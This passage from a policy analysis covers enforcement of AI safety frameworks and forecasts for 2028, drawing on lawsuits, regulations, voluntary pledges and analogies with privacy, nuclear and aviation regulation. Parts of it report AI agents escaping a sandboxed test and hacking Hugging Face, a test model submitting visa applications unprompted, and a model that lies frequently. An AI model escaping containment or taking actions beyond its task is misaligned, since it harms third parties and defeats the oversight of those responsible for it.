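Under the act's original timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

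### Customers and investors

The FTC can also treat a false statement about a framework as deception, but only if the statement matters to customers. Someone choosing a chatbot for homework may not care how its maker tests whether it could help build biological weapons, though a business customer might.

The bigger obstacle may be that the FTC doesn't want to bring such a case. The agency confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But that inquiry concerns harm to consumers, and the agency has been cancelling orders that it thinks burden AI.

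States also have their own deception laws. In June, the Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. In September, Florida asked the court for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. If granted, the order would impose something like a pause that OpenAI couldn't end by itself.

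Under US securities law, regulators and shareholders can also sue a company that sells shares if it misleads investors about facts that matter to an investment. Shareholders have an advantage over the customers whose lawsuits over privacy policies failed because they couldn't show a financial loss. If a company's shares fall when the public learns that it ignored its framework, the loss is easy to measure, although shareholders must still connect it to a false statement.

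Companies can protect themselves by warning investors about risks. Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale says that "errors, misalignment, or security exploits may result in real-world consequences" (quoted in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). An investor who read that would find it harder to claim surprise. Securities law therefore encourages a company to disclose its risks but doesn't require it to reduce them.

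### The first complaints and lawsuits

The earliest public allegation of a breach of SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. A watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman had said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance".

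OpenAI also said that its framework was ambiguous and that its safety report on the model had clarified the wording. This may be true, but it shows another weakness in enforcing a document that a company writes for itself. The company can also offer the official interpretation of an ambiguous sentence, and may do so just as it releases the model that the sentence applies to. California officials wouldn't tell Fortune whether they were investigating.

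A much more serious incident followed in July. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days and gained access to five customer datasets.

SB 53 didn't cover the break-in, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the omission. Most of its categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed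 to provoke it. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

Two lawsuits over the break-in use other laws:

| | LASST's suit | California's suit |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 29 September 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Plaintiff | A legal nonprofit | The attorney general, Rob Bonta |
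| Main claim | OpenAI broke the state's computer crime law | OpenAI misled the public and created a public nuisance |
| Remedies sought | Court orders and legal fees | Court orders, civil penalties, restitution and surrender of profits |

Bot Mutiny explains that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is suing over its own injury, the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the break-in, although Duball describes the case as a class action. LASST needs that injury to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

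LASST also relies on a new California law that bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST must still prove that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's computers, which could be difficult. Its best evidence may be the timeline. According to the complaint, OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later, before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

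California's case is closer to the old privacy cases because Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI had told the public about only 27 cases of agents slipping out of its control in tests, although it admitted more than 80 to investigators (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). Neither article mentions a claim under SB 53.

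California may have had good reasons to use the Unfair Competition Law instead of SB 53. Bonta's office says in an advisory (AGORA, *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*) that lawmakers deliberately wrote the law broadly to cover new kinds of deception. The Unfair Competition Law also lets the state ask for changes to OpenAI's business, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for penalties.

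The fine could be small. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, so if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. The total would be much higher if the court counted each person OpenAI misled as a violation. As with the FTC's orders, the changes the court orders could matter more than the money.

OpenAI replied that California appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published since the break-in. OpenAI has a point about incentives, because much of LASST's complaint draws on those reports. If plaintiffs mainly sue companies that disclose their failures, other companies will disclose less. But California's complaint is partly about incidents that OpenAI allegedly didn't disclose, and penalising non-disclosure would encourage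 companies to disclose more.

Bonta may have another source of authority over OpenAI. When he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement requiring an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. OpenAI presumably can't change that agreement as freely as it can edit its framework.

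### Promises to the White House and the King

Two recent agreements have no enforcement authority behind them. One is the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on about 30 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give internal oversight staff enough power, accept independent audits, and have an independent board-level committee review their progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

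The Joint Commitment has some strengths. It commits xAI, whose own framework is loosely worded, to the same outside evaluation as its rivals, and it took effect while Congress couldn't agree on a law. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that the White House's AI task force later added deadlines. Companies should have safety teams and outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and review committees by 31 January 2027. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the commitment a positive step in many ways but notes that other questions remain unanswered.

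Critics think the Joint Commitment is no substitute for a law. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing AI's risks requires "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers. The privacy record partly supports this criticism. Like the Joint Commitment, the advertising industry's Do Not Track pledge came with a White House announcement and no penalty, and the industry never carried it out. The Joint Commitment's deadlines make it a better promise, because by February outsiders can ask each company to name its evaluator and committee members. However, a company could still meet every deadline with a weak audit.

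The Dumfries House Principles are vaguer. King Charles invited AI companies and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and two months of negotiations followed. By 4 December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed ten principles drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit. The principles promise AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remains under human control. It isn't clear whether they bind anyone.

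It would be hard to say when a company had broken a promise to be "transparent by design", and the FTC rarely pursues claims that vague. Still, supporters can reasonably argue that rival companies need to agree on general aims before they can negotiate rules, and that a public promise to keep humans in control gives employees and journalists something to quote back to the company.

### How the arrangements compare

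The table uses most of the features from the privacy comparison. "Loss on leaving" covers both lost benefits and penalties for quitting. The last column is new, because privacy promises seemed to keep more of their substance when companies couldn't rewrite them. As before, "partly" under "legal backstop" means that only general laws against deception apply. These scores are judgments, especially for arrangements that are only weeks old.

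| Arrangement | Legal backstop | Loss on leaving | Outsiders can check | Independent assessor | Specific, dated promises | Non-industry seats | Company can't rewrite it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | – | Partly | No | Partly | Government-run | No |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes | – | Partly | No | Partly | Government-run | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes | – | Partly | Partly | Partly | Government-run | Partly |
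| Deception and securities law | Partly | – | Partly | No | No | Government-run | No |
| Joint Commitment | Partly | None announced | Partly | Promised | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Dumfries House Principles | Partly | None announced | No | No | No | No | Yes |

For the laws, the last column refers to the company's own framework, since no company can rewrite the law. A single signatory can't rewrite the Joint Commitment or the Dumfries House Principles either, but that limit matters less than it did under Safe Harbor, because a company that leaves seems to lose only goodwill.

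The table leaves out the threat of a law, which is hard to judge for these two agreements. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, but Democrats will lead the next Congress, and several AI companies have asked for rules. For now, signing a voluntary agreement is also a way to influence any later law, as it was with the privacy codes.

The state laws may not last in their current form either. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and Congress has already tried to override state AI rules. According to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), xAI is also challenging, partly on free speech grounds, another California law that requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. A trial court refused to block the law while the case continues, and xAI appealed. LASST, which filed a brief supporting California, expects the appeals court's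 ruling to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. If the court decides that a state can't force an AI company to describe its training data, companies will probably argue that it can't force them to publish a safety framework either.

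## How far does the comparison hold, and what forecasts follow?

The privacy record is a reasonable guide to promises that require little sacrifice from an AI company, such as publishing a report or hiring an auditor. Forecasts based on it are probably too optimistic about promises that require a large sacrifice, because a developer that holds back a model gives up much more than an advertising network that stops tracking someone. They may also underestimate the chance that leading developers will be penalized, since there are few of them and many people watch them.

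The table gives a judgment about how each difference between AI and privacy should move the estimates.

| Difference from privacy | Compliance | Drift | Chance of a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A handful of developers | Slightly higher | Unclear | Higher |
| Sudden, visible harms | Higher after an incident | Slower after an incident | Higher |
| Leaders who say they fear the risk | Slightly higher | Little change | Little change |
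| Staff who can speak out or leave | Slightly higher | Slightly slower | Slightly higher |
| Competition that makes restraint costly | Lower | Much faster | Little change |
| Dangers that are hard to define in advance | Harder to judge | Faster | Lower |
| Breaches hidden inside the company | Lower | Little change | Lower |

### Fewer companies and more visible failures

Safe Harbor grew to more than 3,000 members, and the FTC brought ten cases in the program's first 13 years. Only twelve AI companies had published frameworks by March 2026, so a single office could read them all and follow each company's releases. The leading developers therefore have more in common with the seven large platforms under FTC orders than with the average Safe Harbor member. Three of those seven platforms (43%) eventually paid a penalty, but that rate is too high a starting point for AI developers because most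 of them aren't under an order.

AI failures can also attract attention much faster than privacy violations. When an advertising network misused people's browsing data, they usually never found out. But *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that an Anthropic test model's submission of visa applications prompted the first action by the White House's AI task force. The task force told developers to report such behaviour, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

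Incidents like this keep the threat of regulation alive, and that threat seems to have helped revive the Network Advertising Initiative in 2007. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford notes that Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after the Austin Dam collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. Wildeford worries, however, that the first major AI failure could be too large for anyone to respond in the same way.

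### Leaders and employees who worry

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. An advertising executive seems unlikely to make a similar call about tracking. Anthropic's six-week training delay is some evidence that he means it. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), noted that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

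Fear of the risk doesn't guarantee restraint, though. A leader who thinks rivals are reckless has a reason to stay ahead of them, and that was part of the case for dropping Anthropic's pause commitment. Overconfidence is another problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares the race to an auction, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of the prize. Likewise, the company willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

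Employees can expose problems that outsiders can't see. Duball recounts a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised cybersecurity concerns months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that the company had ignored them. The staff helped the public learn what went wrong, but they didn't prevent the attack.

Google's experience suggests that employee pressure can produce a promise and perhaps make it last longer. After staff protested in 2018, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped the commitment in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape, according to Wildeford. The commitment lasted seven years, twice the median for the early privacy codes. But in 2021 Google had already taken a $1.2 billion contract with Israel that seemed to conflict with it, and the company fired employees who protested against the contract.

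### What it costs to stop

An advertising network that honoured an opt-out lost some revenue from the few people who used it, but an AI developer that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier. Amodei calls even a six-week delay "very substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese rivals seldom exceeds a year.

Wildeford describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them be careful, but each gains by cutting corners, whatever the others do. Thomas (2026) makes a similar argument in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* and wants the industry to write binding rules under government oversight.

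Competition can also distort how companies judge their own models. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgments.

Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who wrote in July 2024 that companies would easily discard scaling policies "once they become inconvenient". Anthropic dropped its pause commitment 19 months later. One correct prediction doesn't prove their theory, but competition is still the best reason to expect faster drift in AI than in privacy. The adjustment for competition should be large for pause commitments and small for promises that take little time to keep, such as publishing a report.

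### Thresholds and hidden breaches

A Safe Harbor member had either renewed its certification or not, but an AI company has to describe a danger before anyone has built the model that might pose it, so even a promise that looks precise leaves room for argument.

xAI's framework of August 2025 contained an unusually clear rule. It barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control may be a greater danger in models that act for their users.

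Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google released a version of Gemini 3 Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said the older evaluations covered Deep Think because it ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects Deep Think had already been using this newer model.

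Outsiders could question both releases because the models and their scores were public. They had no similar way to notice that Anthropic's biological weapons filters weren't running on its contractor platforms. The closest privacy case is Twitter's misuse of phone numbers, which outsiders missed for six years. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that secrecy about testing and safeguards makes it hard to verify a company's claims and to decide who is liable when something goes wrong.

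This difference could shrink. Amodei wants a law that places outside evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's. This is one of five principles that *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines. Until something like that happens, a low number of known breaches shouldn't reassure a forecaster much.

### Would aviation and nuclear power be a better guide?

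Aviation and nuclear power are more hopeful precedents than privacy. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) used accident statistics, regulatory documents and case histories to study both industries, and found that industry bodies had been "key to improving safety outcomes". They concluded that voluntary initiatives could serve an important function in AI too.

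The American nuclear power industry set up its main self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The accident damaged every operator's reputation, and operators realised they were "hostages of each other", as Trout puts it. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer and embarrassing evidence started to emerge, other plant owners pressed the two sides to settle.

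Suppose an operator lets maintenance slip at one of its plants. The system works roughly like this:

1. INPO inspects the plant and gives the operator a poor report card, with recommendations.
2. Other operators put pressure on it, because an accident at its plant would hurt them too.
3. The industry's mutual insurer, which its policyholders control, takes the inspection into account when it sets the operator's premium. It insures only INPO members, so leaving INPO would mean losing the policy.
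4. If none of this works, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission can revoke the operator's licence.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) once leaked damaging information about a plant owner to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the owner's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. No voluntary privacy scheme had all three of inspectors with inside access, a serious loss for members who left, and a regulator that could close a member's business.

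Since 1975, federal law had required every nuclear operator to help pay for a major accident at any American plant, but only after it happened. This shared liability alone didn't lead operators to create an effective safety body, which they did only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Trout thinks companies have a better reason to watch one another when they pay premiums in advance to an insurer they control. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in this conclusion, although his employer didn't fund the research.

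Aviation offers a different lesson about honesty. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses proposals to copy two aviation practices: keeping incident reports separate from liability and having an independent authority investigate. According to Wildeford, airlines also began with voluntary standards that later became the basis for federal rules, so the voluntary stage led to law instead of replacing it.

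| What helped | Nuclear power or aviation | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared losses | Nuclear operators insure one another | A shared reputation, but no industry-wide mutual insurer |
| Peer inspection | INPO inspects plants | No equivalent |
| Strong regulator | Can revoke a nuclear operator's licence | The EU can restrict a model; the US has no comparable licence |
| Reporting without blame | Aviation separates reports from liability | Plaintiffs use companies' reports against them |

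The Frontier Model Forum is AI's nearest equivalent to INPO, and Trout thinks it has "a very long way to go". The Frontier Model Forum (2026) itself says that, compared with aviation and nuclear energy, the field is still in the early stages of developing ways to share information and report incidents.

The American government's role is also much weaker. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman lead the AI task force. But developers chose to join the Joint Commitment and can presumably leave it. A separate executive order lets some developers give the government limited access to new models before release. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* objects that this system depends heavily on companies' willingness to take part.

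Nuclear power may also be a poor match because its technology changes slowly, whereas a new AI model can make an old risk assessment obsolete within months. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* makes this point and suggests looking at faster-moving fields such as financial markets. Thomas's proposal also comes from finance, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that an AI version would handle national security secrets, which financial examiners don't, and that foreign governments might not trust an industry-funded American body.

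Simpson and colleagues also picked two industries in which self-regulation had worked. Adding the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, whose members improved no faster than other companies, would make the rival class's record look weaker. Aviation and nuclear power show what voluntary bodies can achieve with strong support, but AI has little of that support yet. These two cases therefore justify raising the forecasts about audits slightly, and raising them more if AI companies create a body like INPO. The nuclear industry created INPO only after a serious accident.

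### Five forecasts for the end of 2028

No one seems to have published probabilities for any of the questions below. The closest are forecasts by the AI Futures Project, which estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. These forecasts concern the effect of a pause, not whether companies will promise one. The group's Eli Lifland discusses the delay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026).

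| By the end of 2028, will... | Privacy base rate | This reference's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| another developer weaken a stated safeguard? | 21% per company | 80% (65–90%) |
| a developer pay a penalty for departing from its published framework? | 2–5% per breach | 20% (10–35%) |
| all six signatories of the Joint Commitment have completed audits and working board committees? | 70–75% per company | 45% (25–60%) |
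| an outside auditor publish a finding of non-compliance? | No published finding | 30% (15–50%) |
| a company restore a pause commitment it weakened or dropped? | None of eight within two years | 20% (10–35%) |

These estimates depend on one another. A serious AI accident would probably raise all of the last four, so several surprises in the same direction are more likely than if the estimates were independent.

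### Another weakened safeguard, step by step

By July 2026, reviewers had already criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pause commitments. This question covers the other eight companies in METR's comparison, including Amazon and xAI. The answer is yes if one of them publishes a new framework that removes or loosens a threshold, a required safeguard or a condition for stopping, and an outside group documents the change.

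1. The privacy codes had seven major weakenings or endings in 60.5 years, which is 0.116 a year.
2. From early December 2026 to the end of 2028 is 2.07 years. The chance for one company is therefore 1 − e^(−0.116 × 2.07), or 21%.
3. If the eight companies acted independently, the chance that none would weaken a safeguard is 0.79^8, or 15%. The chance that at least one would is 85%.
4. They don't act independently. With the correlation of 0.3 used for the privacy cases, eight companies provide about as much information as 2.6 independent ones. The chance of at least one weakening falls to 1 − 0.79^2.6, or 46%.
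5. The AI frameworks had four weakenings in about 19.3 years, or 0.207 a year. The same steps give 97% without the correlation and 67% with it.
6. The average of 85%, 46%, 97% and 67% is 74%.

Treating correlated companies as a smaller number of independent ones is only a rough shortcut, so the average deserves little confidence. The base rates cover major weakenings of central promises, while this question covers the weakening of any stated safeguard, which makes a yes more likely. But several of the eight companies made promises so vague that there is little to weaken, and a company that openly retreated soon after the Hugging Face attack could expect bad publicity. On balance, these points raise the estimate slightly, to 80%.

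California's requirement to publish and justify changes should make this question easier to settle. If none of the eight has weakened a safeguard by the end of 2027, the estimate for the remaining year should fall to about 50%. A new clause tying safeguards to rivals' actions would settle the question immediately.

### A first penalty

A penalty counts if a court or regulator imposes it or a company pays it in a settlement, and if the official documents allege that the company departed from its published framework or misled people about following it. California's suit against OpenAI would count only if it ended in such a penalty.

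Gallagher describes three disputed releases, by xAI, Google and OpenAI, within about six months. At that pace there would be roughly a dozen by the end of 2028. If half are real breaches that some law covers, and each has the 2–5% chance of punishment suggested by the privacy record, the chance of at least one penalty is 11–26%.

The small number of developers, New York's new AI office and the European Commission's enforcement powers all make an enforcement case more likely. But one may not come soon, since the FTC took nine years to bring its first Safe Harbor case. Companies can also limit their exposure by promising less in the documents the law covers. Gallagher says that Anthropic's compliance framework defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, which would make a breach hard to prove.

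A lawsuit under SB 53, or a formal European decision that cites a company's framework, should roughly double the estimate of 20%. If a court decides that states can't compel companies to publish frameworks, the estimate should fall to about 10%, most of which would reflect the chance of European action.

### Audits and board committees

The Joint Commitment's deadlines are less demanding than they first appear. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that companies face a December deadline for hiring outside auditors but none for finishing the audits. The companies need only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January.

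This forecast comes true only if all six companies have completed at least one outside audit and held a committee meeting to review compliance, with public confirmation of both. If each has a 72.5% chance and they act independently, the chance that all six succeed is 0.725^6, or about 15%. If they all succeed or fail together, it is 72.5%. The actual chance is probably in between, because the companies face the same political pressure but have very different attitudes to outside scrutiny.

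These promises demand less of companies than a pause would, and companies have almost two years after the deadlines to catch up. But the answer is no if even one company fails to do so, and the advertising industry did not keep the Do Not Track pledge it made at the White House. The estimate of 45% would rise to about 55% if all six companies name their auditors on time, and would fall below 10% if any of them leaves the agreement.

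It is less likely that an auditor will publicly say that a company broke its promises. Such a statement counts only if the auditor has access to non-public information and the published report names a specific commitment that the company failed to keep. METR's statement that Anthropic's risk report was "far from adequate" wouldn't count, because METR criticised the evidence without alleging a breach.

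The privacy record has very few comparable audits. When an assessor found serious gaps at Facebook, the public learned about them from the FTC, not from a report the assessor published. Suppose the six signatories each have two audits by the end of 2028, a third of the audits find serious problems, and one in ten of those findings becomes public as a named breach. The chance of at least one publicly named breach is then 1 − (1 − 1/30)^12, or about 33%.

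The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. It may be too low because Anthropic is willing to publish critical reviews, or too high because companies will choose and probably pay their auditors. Lowering the estimate modestly to 30% also allows for audits that never finish. Gallagher expects Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance framework because the framework is easy to satisfy, so it matters a great deal what the auditors agree to check. Raising the estimate to 50% would be justified if auditors' contracts let them publish without the company's approval.

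### Could a pause commitment come back?

The answer is yes if Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta again publishes a promise to stop training or releasing a model whenever the required safeguards aren't ready, without an exception for what rivals do. The delay Anthropic announced in November doesn't count, because the company didn't promise to do the same next time.

Eight of the privacy commitments weakened or ended, and none recovered within two years. The Network Advertising Initiative revived its code after five or six years, and TRUSTe seems to have resumed its full yearly reviews after about seven. This suggests a low starting estimate, probably 5–10%, for the chance that any one AI company restores a weakened commitment within two years.

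AI offers better reasons for hope than privacy did. Amodei has said that Anthropic "would stop" if it believed that nobody could build AI safely, and OpenAI has also expressed support for pacing development, according to Mowshowitz. Because any of four companies could restore a commitment, the estimate rises to 20%.

The estimate isn't higher because the original problem remains. Amodei still opposes a general pause. His main proposal is a law binding every developer, which would reduce the need for one company to promise alone. Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Such an agreement, or an American law with a pause requirement, could raise the estimate above 50%, because companies would probably write the requirement into their frameworks. If Anthropic resumes training in January without making the security improvements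 it delayed training for, the estimate should fall to about 10%.
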